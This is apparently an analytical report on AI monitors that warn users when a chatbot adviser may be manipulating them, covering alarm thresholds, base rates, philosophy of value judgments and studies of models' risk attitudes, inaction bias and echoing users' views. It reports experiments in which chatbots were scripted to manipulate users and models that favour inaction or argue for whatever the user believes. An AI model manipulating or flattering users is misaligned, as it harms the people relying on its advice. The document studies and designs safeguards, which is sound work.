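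The calculation uses the script to determine which messages were manipulative, but the chatbot wrote its messages live and did not always manipulate when instructed to. When the two lead authors independently read a sample of messages without seeing the script, each found a manipulative pattern in 45 of the 51 messages that should have had one (88%) and in 2 of the 99 that should have been clean.

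This matters much more for the misses than for the false alarms. If 12% of the scripted manipulation never happened, that is 1.2 of every 10 scripted messages, and the classifier "missed" 1.27, so nearly all of its misses could have been correct silences. Manipulation in 2% of the clean messages would justify less than half an alarm per person, out of about four. In the extreme case where the classifier stayed silent on every scripted message that lacked its pattern, d′ would be about 3.2 and c about −0.8. The classifier would then be much better at recognising manipulation, and much more biased towards warning, than the raw figures suggest.

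### When manipulation is rare

About a third of the messages in the watchdog experiment were meant to be manipulative, and these triggered roughly two-thirds of the alarms. If only 1 in 100 messages were manipulative in ordinary use, 10,000 messages would include 100 manipulative ones. The watchdog would catch about 87 of those, but it would also raise about 2,240 alarms on the 9,900 honest messages. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be right, even though its detection and false-alarm rates would be the same as before.

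False alarms also add up over a conversation. If the errors were independent, an honest adviser who sent ten messages would set off at least one alarm 92% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, since an adviser with a warm manner may set off the flattery alarm repeatedly. Some honest advisers would then get constant warnings while others got none.

A monitor should therefore demand stronger evidence where manipulation is rare. Swets and colleagues give a formula for how much stronger, which in terms of the two costs is:

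warn when the likelihood ratio > (share of honest messages / share of manipulative messages) × (C_F / C_M)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the message is manipulative, divided by its probability if the message is honest. Setting a threshold on this ratio is the same rule as before, except that it separates the evidence in the message from how common manipulation is. If 1 message in 100 is manipulative and a false alarm is as bad as a missed manipulation, a warning is worthwhile only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely under manipulation as under honesty.

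The formula shows how a monitor as sensitive as the watchdog (d′ of 1.9) should behave at that rate, depending on how bad a miss is:

| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Manipulative messages caught | Honest messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.04% | 65% |
| 9 | 37% | 1.3% | 22% |
| about 140 | 87% | 23% | 4% |

The bottom row shows the watchdog's actual behavior. Its threshold would be the best one only for someone who thought a miss was about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. At the rate of manipulation in the experiment, the same threshold implies a ratio of less than 3. The exact ratios depend on the bell curves, especially at the extremes, but the gap between 3 and 140 is too large to be an accident of the model. Someone who moved the watchdog from the laboratory to a browser without changing its settings would be making a very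 different judgment about costs.

A designer who fixes the false alarm rate is still judging how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Swets and colleagues mention this option, in which the designer decides that, say, a 10% rate is tolerable and sets the monitor to catch as much as possible within that limit. For a monitor with the watchdog's sensitivity, where 1 message in 100 is manipulative, a 10% limit makes sense only if a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Maximising the share of correct decisions also involves such a judgment, because it treats the two errors as equally bad.

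### Choosing a model also chooses a threshold

The watchdog's classifier gives a category rather than a probability, so no one can set its threshold directly. The threshold depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Swets and colleagues complained about similar statistical programs, which give a yes or no "based on some often unexplained decision threshold".

The nine models that Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered for the job raised between 3 and 54 false alarms on about 60 neutral messages. A model could raise more false alarms because it was worse at telling manipulative messages from neutral ones, which d′ measures, or because it was readier to warn, which c measures. Two models raised 18 false alarms each, but one missed a single manipulative message and the other missed eight, so the first was better (d′ of about 2.4 against 1.1). The model with only 3 false alarms missed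 15 of the 30 manipulative messages. It was better at telling the messages apart than the model that missed eight (d′ of about 1.6), but much more reluctant to warn (c of +0.8).

The researchers picked Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed best with the script, with 5 false alarms and 2 misses. Another model had 11 false alarms and no misses. On those 90 messages, the second model is the better choice if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, since it avoids two misses but adds six false alarms. Many people who worry about manipulation would say that a miss is that bad. If only 1 message in 100 were manipulative, however, a miss would have to be about 150 times as bad for the second model to be the better choice. The models differ by only two misses, so this comparison is weak evidence about which is really better. But it does show that ranking models by accuracy treats a miss and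 a false alarm as equally bad, even if nobody has decided that they are.

In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the balance between protection and false alarms also varied with the model. A company that switches its monitor to a newer or cheaper model may change how often users get warnings, even if it keeps the instructions exactly the same.

### How many advisers must be manipulative before the warden helps?

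A similar calculation tells us when it is worth having a monitor at all. Let q be the share of advisers who are manipulative. With human users, the warden cut manipulative advisers' success by 35.0 percentage points and honest advisers' success by 8.6. In every 100 decisions, it therefore prevents about 35.0 × q wrong ones and causes about 8.6 × (1 − q). If all wrong decisions cost the same, it does more good than harm when

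q > 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 0.20

So more than about one adviser in five would have to be manipulative to pass the break-even point. In the experiment, half were. In the simulations, the effects were 22.3 and 14.8 points, which puts the break-even rate at about 40%, or 30% with the researchers' statistically adjusted figures. Wachowiak and colleagues do not report break-even rates, so these were calculated from their results.

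The human break-even rate could be anywhere from zero to about 36%, given the margin of error on the 8.6 points. The calculation assumes that users decide correctly whenever a manipulative adviser fails, but someone who avoids the fund a broker is pushing may still pick the worse of the other two. It also assumes that users would respond to the warden in the same way however often they met manipulation, which seems unlikely.

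The largest assumption is that all wrong decisions are equally bad. This is reasonable in the hiring scenario, where the user ends up with the weaker candidate either way, but not in the file scenario. There, a miss gives a stranger's software access to the whole home directory, while a false alarm mostly makes the user paste in some text. If a wrong decision caused by manipulation is nine times as bad as one caused by the warden, the break-even rate falls to about 3% on the human figures and 7% on the simulated ones. The same warden could then be well worth having for someone who installs unfamiliar software, but a nuisance for someone who hires with a trusted adviser's help.

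### The person who hears the alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the user does next, although so far we have treated it as a fixed number. A user who checks the warning and dismisses it loses a few seconds, while one who obeys it may pass up a good investment. The harm from a miss also depends on the user, because manipulation they would have seen through without a warning does them no harm.

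*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a human operator, who then looks at the evidence and decides. The paper modelled the operator and the alarm as two detectors watching "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that each sees some of what the other sees and both make errors. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best detection and false alarm rates. The paper showed that this threshold is not the best one for the operator and the alarm together, and that taking the operator's workload into account when setting it can greatly improve their combined performance.

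The user reads the same conversation as the protective monitor, so they may catch some manipulation unaided. Suppose a miss and a false alarm would do equal harm if the user always believed the monitor, so that the threshold is 0.5. If the user would catch four out of five manipulative messages unaided, a miss does only a fifth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. If the user would also recognise and ignore half of the false alarms, it falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. A monitor should therefore warn a sceptical expert less often than a trusting beginner, because using the same threshold for both will give either the expert too many warnings or the beginner too few.

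A control room operator can check a gauge, and often finds out soon afterwards whether the alarm was right. The user of a protective monitor has few ways to check whether an adviser has a hidden goal, and may never find out. Users will be slower than operators to learn which alarms to ignore, so a threshold that relies on them to filter out false alarms is riskier for a protective monitor than for a power plant.

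Warnings can also change the user's own threshold. Someone who hears that an adviser may be manipulative might get better at recognising manipulation (a higher d′ in signal detection theory) or might just become more suspicious of everything (a lower c). Researchers studying warnings about false news have measured this by showing people true stories as well as false ones and seeing whether they reject both.

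Suppose a reader rejects 69% of false headlines and 31% of true ones. After a warning, the reader rejects 84% of the false headlines and 50% of the true ones. A study that used only false headlines would report a 15-point improvement. But d′ is 1 both before and after the warning, so the reader has become more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Some warnings make people more suspicious of true news as well as false news. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people explainer videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people readier to call online news false, but signal detection analysis showed no improvement in their ability to tell true news from false. *Interventions against Misinformation also Increase Skepticism toward Reliable Sources*, a University of Zurich summary of experiments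 in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, reports that fact-checking and media literacy campaigns made people distrust genuine news as well as fake news. It also notes that few people come across false information in daily life, which makes the extra distrust more harmful because most of it falls on true stories.

Other results are more encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people on "inoculation", which means showing people weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they recognise the techniques later. Inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrustful in general. But they also cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but better at judging what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

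The effect may also depend on the audience. *Striking the balance between fake and real* found that media literacy messages had no overall effect on people's ability to tell true information from false. The messages reduced belief in misinformation only under some conditions, and they sometimes lowered people's ratings of accurate information. People's existing trust in the media was a key factor.

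These studies concern news, and most tested general lessons given in advance rather than alerts about a particular message. A monitor that names a specific tactic may work more like inoculation than like a general warning about AI. But if manipulation is rare and most alerts are false, users will mostly learn from mistaken examples, which seems a poor way to improve their judgment.

### Could the monitor just report a probability?

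Philosophers of science had a version of this argument in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot leave values out of their work. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that "how sure we need to be" depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

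A monitor that tells the user "this adviser is manipulating you" has accepted a hypothesis in this sense, and C_F / (C_F + C_M) is Rudner's "how sure". His claim was about what accepting a hypothesis involves, whether or not anyone notices, so it applies even if nobody at the watchdog project ever judged a miss to be 140 times as bad as a false alarm. He left the question of what goes through scientists' minds to psychology and sociology. He also thought that making such judgments "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leaves an essential part of the method out of control, as happens when a threshold depends on which language model was cheapest that month.

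In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report probabilities, leaving the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict that the vaccine is safe can serve both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help either, because it gives the wrong answer wherever less is at stake.

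The two fund investors are in the same position as the doctor and the vet. If the monitor reports a 20% chance of manipulation, the user with a coefficient of 0.33 can be right to carry on and the user with a coefficient of 0.5 can be right to back out. A monitor that sets its threshold to protect the more cautious user would fail the other. Jeffrey allows one alternative, that the scientist decide each case separately. For a monitor, this would mean learning each user's costs and attitude to risk.

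Rudner had already argued that reporting only probabilities still requires a value judgment, because to state that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p. Suppose the monitor's best estimate is 20%, but the true probability could easily be 30%. The user with a threshold of 25% should act differently in the two cases, and how carefully the monitor should check its estimate before reporting it depends on how much harm an error would do.

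Jeffrey replied that the scientist should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they could not save the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. In practice, a user can act on an estimate of 20% without anyone having settled that it is exactly right, just as people act on a weather forecast. So the obvious worry about Jeffrey's reply, an endless regress of probabilities for probabilities, need not be serious.

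Rudner's reply does more damage when applied to the choices made before the monitor reports a probability. The monitor has to assume how common manipulation is. Evidence that justified a 50% estimate in the watchdog experiment would justify less than 2% if only 1 message in 100 were manipulative. Nobody knows the true rate for a given user, and a designer who errs on the high side "to be safe" has put a judgment about costs inside the probability, where the user can't see it. The choice of model matters in the same way, because the nine watchdog models are in effect nine methods for calculating how far evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described choosing such a method as a practical decision, and Jeffrey concedes in a footnote that his difficulty may reappear in that choice.

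A monitor also has to put its estimate into words. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because they have to communicate their results in a particular form, and partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. The warden had to choose between medium risk, high risk and silence, so turning even a good probability estimate into a message would have required two thresholds. Showing users the number itself would remove those two, but users would soon stop noticing a number beside every message. If the monitor shows the number only when it is high enough to be worth reading, someone has to set that threshold.

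## What attitudes to risk do language models have?

If nobody deliberately sets a monitor's alarm threshold, the threshold depends partly on the language model it runs on, which may have its own attitude to risk. Researchers have measured these attitudes in several ways and found that they differ between models. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose more cautiously than the people it was asked to imitate, while six models from 2025 clustered near the human average. Training and instructions can both shift a model's attitude. But almost all of this evidence comes from models that make choices or give advice, so it may not apply to monitors, which judge someone else's advice.

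### Lotteries with known odds

The standard method comes from experimental economics. Researchers offer the model a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with all the odds stated, and then look for the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, that best predicts its choices. Since even a steady chooser sometimes picks the option it usually rejects, they often assume that the chance of picking the riskier lottery rises smoothly with its advantage in average utility:

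P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [U(risky) − U(safe)]))

Here U is the average utility of a lottery, which depends on γ, and β measures how closely the choices follow utility. When β is 0, the model is equally likely to choose either lottery, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the one with the higher utility.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used lottery questions that people in four cities had already answered in surveys. One of the Sydney questions offered a choice between 8 for certain and an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which is worth 10.25 on average. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and told the models to answer as that person. They then estimated γ from the real and the simulated answers.

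| City (respondents) | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (64) | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong (997) | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka (101) | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing (145) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In the earlier example of two funds, the choice switches from the gamble (Fund A) to the certain payment (Fund B) at a coefficient of about 0.65. Someone with the average Sydney coefficient would therefore take Fund A, while GPT-4o's imitation of them would take Fund B. GPT-4o and o1-mini both make the same mistake for Dhaka, where the respondents were taxi drivers. For Nanjing, both overstate people's caution, but not enough to change the choice of fund. Song and colleagues describe both models as generally more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini understated people's caution in Hong Kong, where it would pick Fund A for people who would on average pick Fund B.

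These coefficients describe how the models predict other people choose, which may differ from how the models would choose with no role to play. The predictions may be more useful for understanding a monitor, because a monitor that tries to allow for the user's attitude to risk has to guess it from a few clues, much as GPT-4o did here. GPT-4o guessed badly, giving its simulated populations much the same bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the real distributions varied and sometimes nearly had two peaks. Its coefficient for Nanjing also rose from 0.36 to 0.95 when Song and colleagues wrote the profiles in Chinese instead of English, enough to move the same imaginary people from Fund A to Fund B.

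A coefficient is also useful only if the utility function it comes from predicts the model's choices well. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) criticize many earlier studies for interpreting a fitted utility function without checking this. They tried a wide range of functions on six small open-weight models. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of one version of Llama, but only 60% of those of a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, where guessing at random would have predicted 50%. One could still calculate a coefficient for the second model, but it would be very little help in predicting the model's choices.

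### Separating perceived danger from the choice

When the odds are stated, there is little room to disagree about the facts. Most advice comes without stated odds, so a chooser may be cautious because they dislike risk or because they overestimate the danger. A monitor's false alarms can have the same two causes.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking for both a danger rating and a decision. They tested 100 people and six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max), running each model 100 times on each of three tasks.

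In the first task, the model flew a simulated drone across a grid in a hidden wind. Sideways corrections counted as cautious and pressing forward as bold. In the second, it monitored a patient's changing vital signs and assigned one of five levels of urgency. In the third, it divided a portfolio between assets of low, medium and high volatility. With each decision, the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5), and fitted a curve for each model of its expected decision at each level of danger. They used the curve's average height to measure the model's attitude to risk. This let them compare how two models act when both rate a market's danger at 70.

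The models were mostly consistent. When danger ratings were similar, each model usually made the same decision, from 80% of the time for Grok 4 to nearly always for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in the triage and portfolio tasks. In the drone task, five of them kept that order, but Grok 4 went from the most cautious of the six to the boldest. A developer who measured Grok 4's attitude to risk on investments and assumed it was the same elsewhere could be badly wrong.

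The method also doesn't completely separate belief from choice. Models may use the 0 to 100 scale differently, so a model that rates everything a 70 will look bold even if it behaves like the others. In the drone task, models gave their ratings after the flight, and one that had flown recklessly into walls might well rate the course as dangerous. The triage task penalised underestimating the severity of a patient's condition more heavily than overestimating it, so some of the caution there was a sensible response to the scoring.

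People's attitudes to risk ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models' attitudes fell within a narrow band near the human average. This counts against the idea that language models are generally more cautious than their users. A monitor built on any of these models would still be too cautious for some users and too bold for others, and switching models would do little for the people at either extreme.

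Another recent experiment found larger differences between models, though it had no human players for comparison. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models play Texas Hold'em poker. Each played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself and another 30 against the other five. The researchers counted how often a model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared.

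Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18% to 23% of hands when playing against copies of themselves, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. These habits largely persisted when different models played at the same table, though GPT-5.4 became even more active and Gemini even more cautious. Gemini's caution meant that it won fewer hands at these mixed tables, 8% of the total compared with 31% for GPT-5.4. But hands won are a poor guide to money won, because a player who enters many hands also loses money on many of them.

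The models also reacted differently when the stakes rose. Rong and colleagues increased the compulsory bet in steps from 1% of each player's chips to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back its play sharply, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini barely changed. These differences can't be summarized in a single number for "risk attitude". It is also hard to infer risk attitude from poker, because a model may fold often either because it is risk-averse or because it underrates its cards.

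### Changing a model's attitude from the inside

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) directly changed a model's attitude to risk and looked at what else changed. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Google. First they offered it two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100 at different odds. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a new random one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. Gambles the model prefers stay in longer, so the record of which gambles were kept shows its preferences.

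Next they looked for the pattern in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that best predicted those preferences. Adding this pattern while the model was running made it choose riskier options, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. This worked on new gambles, such as a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000.

The same pattern also affected tasks without lotteries. It shifted the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities were, from bungee jumping to betting on horses, and changed the model's wording when it completed sentences about them. The model more often wrote that something was "wrong" or "never right" when pushed towards caution, and more often used phrases like "slightly risky" and "a minor offense" when pushed towards risk. The effect varied between sentences, and even when pushed towards risk, the model called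 cheating in an exam "a very bad idea".

This experiment comes closest to what a monitor does, because a warning is also writing about somebody else's conduct. If the pattern that makes a model avoid gambles also makes it see more danger and express more disapproval, a risk-averse monitor might describe an honest broker's pitch for Fund A in harsher terms than the same broker's pitch for Fund B. This result also complicates Sun and colleagues' attempt to separate perceived danger from choice, since one intervention in Gemma changed both. But Zhu and colleagues changed the model's risk attitude artificially, and ordinary differences in risk attitude between models may not come with differences in tone.

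### Does safety training make models more cautious?

Companies train chatbots to avoid causing harm, and this could plausibly make them wary of risk in general. The most striking evidence that it does is old. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave models $10 and asked how much they would stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling the stake and losing it. A version of Mistral 7B with little previous safety training staked $6.98 on average. After training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, it staked $1.82.

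The bet gains nothing on average, so a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer one stake to another, and a risk-averse investor should stake nothing. The lower stake was therefore more cautious but no worse. A choice between an American share index and ten-year government bonds is more informative, because caution there usually costs money. When the model was given returns from outside recessions, the proportion of money it put into the index fell from 54% before training to 35% after. When it was given returns from recessions, the proportion fell from 43% to 4%. Telling the trained model to be risk-loving did not undo the effect.

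This may not have been caution in the economist's sense. Ouyang and colleagues used only about 60 examples for each of the three principles, far fewer than a company would use. They also had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict whether capital spending would rise or fall. After training, the average score dropped from 0.124 to 0.001, on a scale where "no change" and "no information" both count as zero. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, which would look like risk aversion when the question is about a bet. It did no worse than before on a test of general ability, so it had not simply become less capable.

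Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference using a 13-question survey that financial planners use, in which a lower score means more caution. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 with chat training and 27.8 without it, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.7 with it and 26.9 without it. All four scores fall in the survey's "average" band. Chat training includes much besides safety, so the drop may not be due to safety training.

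Instructions affected the scores far more than the choice of model did. With neutral wording, the six models that Wang and colleagues tested scored within about five points of one another, but the chat version of Qwen scored 15.9 with a cautious prompt and 44.6 with an aggressive one. A monitor's instructions therefore need as much care as the choice of its model. For example, the security role in the warden's instructions may itself have made the model more cautious.

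Newer models may also have less extreme attitudes to risk. Bini, Cong and colleagues report that on questions about preferences, models answer more like people as they become larger or more advanced. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback pulls models towards an average attitude, which would explain why the models they tested had such similar attitudes. They can't confirm this from behaviour alone. They would need to compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

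### Do models prefer doing nothing?

A bias towards inaction is different from risk aversion, because doing nothing can be the riskier course. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models advising on realistic moral dilemmas favoured inaction more strongly than people did. There is better evidence that training plays a part in this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but the version without chat training did not.

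*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 218 pairs of dilemmas, compared with only 13 in Cheung and colleagues' study. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop them. The answers should be yes and then no if the priority is to end the deer's suffering, or no and then yes if killing it is wrong. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers have only the driver's inaction in common.

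Eight models answered no both times in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, and five others did so in 6% to 25%. Within each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is a close relative of the model in the watchdog. Three of the thirteen models answered yes both times more often than no both times. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, answered yes both times in 23% of cases and no both times in 6%.

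These rates overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, expecting those dilemmas to bring out the bias. The first eight models averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas but about 17% on a random sample from the full set. The rates also depend on how the models are prompted, which makes it hard to treat the bias as a settled trait. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average fell from 30% to 14%, although they answered yes both times more often. When they had to give a tentative answer and then imagine the reverse situation, the average rose to 57%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers.

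It's also unclear how an inaction bias would affect a monitor. It could make the monitor warn less, since the monitor's own inaction is silence. It could also make the monitor's warnings favor inaction by the user, such as declining the fund or refusing the file access. A monitor could show both effects, rarely speaking but advising the user to wait whenever it does.

### What the models advise, and whether people follow

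Models that seem cautious in a lottery can give fairly bold advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, sent these to GPT-5.2, and simulated the finances of people who followed the answers for life. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, whereas many real people own none. The advice was more conservative about saving, and almost everyone had more than $10,000 saved by age 30.

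This is roughly what a conventional financial planner would recommend, which suggests that a model's attitude to risk may come partly from received wisdom about particular products. A monitor with the same habits might treat a pitch for an index fund as unremarkable and a pitch for a single company's shares as suspicious, whatever their expected values.

GPT-5.2 also recommended that men hold more of their money in shares than women. To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a sentence such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified shares came from differences in what men and women had written, and one-third came from the stated gender alone. The first part may be appropriate, since people who describe different circumstances or worries should get different advice, but that can't justify the effect of the added sentence,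 because the requests were otherwise identical. Stating the writer's race made almost no difference.

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, found a similar contrast in the advice GPT-4o gave to invented Indian users. It more often steered women towards careful saving and basic financial literacy, and men towards investment and starting a business. The study's largest figure, a 60% gap in men's favour, concerns the wealth, income and savings the model assumed the users already had, not the advice it gave them. Those assumptions could explain some of the difference in advice, because a model that takes women to be poorer may advise them more cautiously without assuming that they have a different attitude to risk. A monitor with wrong beliefs about the user's finances can correct them by asking about those finances. If it also assumes that women want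 less risk, it needs to ask how much risk the user is willing to take.

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who follow the advice, so their results don't show whether real people would take more or less risk after reading it. People do respond to a model's slant in other settings. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes research in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Buying a product is very different from choosing how much of one's savings to risk. The warden's investment scenario is closer to that choice, since the people who had a monitor moved away from the fund with the highest expected value, but the researchers in that study did not measure the users' or the warden's attitude to risk.

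### From choosing to warning

None of these experiments asked a model to decide whether an adviser was manipulating someone. A model that is very reluctant to gamble could still recognise false urgency as well as any other model, and could warn equally often whichever fund the adviser recommended. It is also uncertain whether caution would make a monitor warn more or less. A cautious monitor might warn early because a missed manipulation could be disastrous, or hold back because it might accuse an honest adviser.

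To test whether a model's risk attitude carries over to its monitoring, researchers could write pairs of honest pitches, one for Fund A and one for Fund B, that are equally insistent and accurate. They could use models with known coefficients as monitors and count each model's false alarms on each pitch. If risk attitude carries over, models with higher coefficients should have a larger gap between their false alarms on A and on B. Comparing the two pitches within each model matters because some models warn more about everything.

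Such a correlation could still have another cause, since models differ in many ways besides their attitude to risk. Zhu and colleagues' method allows a stronger test. Researchers could use it to make a single monitor more risk-averse by changing its internals, then see whether the gap widens on the same pitches. They would also test the monitor on manipulative pitches to check that its sensitivity hasn't changed.

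The monitor should also estimate the probability of manipulation, separately from deciding whether to warn. If the more risk-averse version gives the same probabilities but warns sooner about Fund A, its risk attitude is affecting its threshold for warning, which a designer could correct by setting the threshold separately. If it gives the pitch for Fund A a higher probability of manipulation, its risk attitude has affected the detection itself, and a monitor that reported only probabilities would still pass the bias on to the user. Gemma's danger ratings changed along with its choices, so the second outcome is a serious possibility.

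## Do LLM judges favour particular values or groups of people?

Besides differing from its user in its attitude to risk, a monitor can have moral or political leanings and can treat people differently depending on who they are. A monitor is a kind of LLM judge (a large language model that scores or classifies text or behaviour), and researchers have looked for both sorts of bias in LLM judges. Wachowiak and colleagues say their own warden could show "more suspicion toward specific value systems or demographics", but they did not measure this. Only about 60 people used the warden, too few for a useful comparison between groups.

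A monitor could be biased in three ways. It may flag some advisers more readily than others, warning about a pitch for Fund A from one adviser but not about the same pitch from another. It may protect some users more than others, warning only some of them about the same message. Or it may treat some values as signs of manipulation. Suppose an honest adviser reminds a user who is thinking of moving abroad that their parents will need them. People who put family duty first would consider that a legitimate reason, but a monitor that watches for appeals to guilt, as the warden does, might flag it as manipulation.

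Experiments on LLM judges are most relevant to the suspicion of advisers, because several of them kept an answer the same and changed only the information the judge had about its author. The evidence of unequal protection comes mainly from chatbots that refuse requests. The evidence about values comes from chatbots that give advice and from judges that rate refusals. None of these studies asked a judge whether an adviser was manipulating anyone, so they are all indirect evidence about monitors.

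### How far do a model's own opinions shape its advice?

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, compared a model's replies to two users who lean opposite ways. This method can detect bias on questions with no right answer, where there are no mistakes to count. They used 220 questions, with 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI systems. Each question had two opposing answers, for example that governments should or should not cancel student debt.

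The researchers first made each of six models pick one of the two answers, six times per question, and treated its usual pick as its position, which need not reflect a belief. Then, in fresh conversations, they made three kinds of request. In the advocacy requests, the user wanted the strongest argument for a stated side. In the hypothetical requests, someone else had asked the user the question, and the user leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through. In the advice requests, the decision was the user's own, such as whether to stand up now that their plane has landed. Every request came in two mirrored versions, one for each side.

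Two LLM judges scored each reply from −4 to +4 for which side it supported and how strongly. The researchers set the sign so that a positive score always favours the model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the request leans towards the model's side, and s₂ the score when it leans the other way. Then

own influence: m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence: d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

m measures how far the replies favour the model's side regardless of who is asking, and d measures how far they follow the user. A model that fully backs every user scores 4 and −4, which gives m = 0 and d = 4. A model that argues for its own side with every user scores 4 both times, which gives m = 4 and d = 0.

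Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, picked the view that it is fine to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply scored 1.5 when the user agreed and 2.0 when the user disagreed, so m was 1.75 and d was −0.25. Both replies offered to test the user's view "rather than just confirm it", and both favoured the model's answer, slightly more strongly when the user disagreed.

When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average d of 3.87 and an m close to zero, so they can set their own position aside. They did this much less when a user wanted help thinking, and the models differed widely in how much. The table shows the averages for the hypothetical requests on public policy, the subject on which the models pushed their own views least. The two columns of average replies are calculated from m and d.

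| Model | m | d | Average reply to a user who shares the model's view | Average reply to a user who opposes it | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
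| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly argued for whatever the user already thought, while Claude Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict. Grok's replies to users who disagreed with it were nearly neutral on average, a milder effect than Pradhan and colleagues suggest when they describe Grok as overriding the user. But their description fits some questions, such as student debt, where all six of Grok's replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

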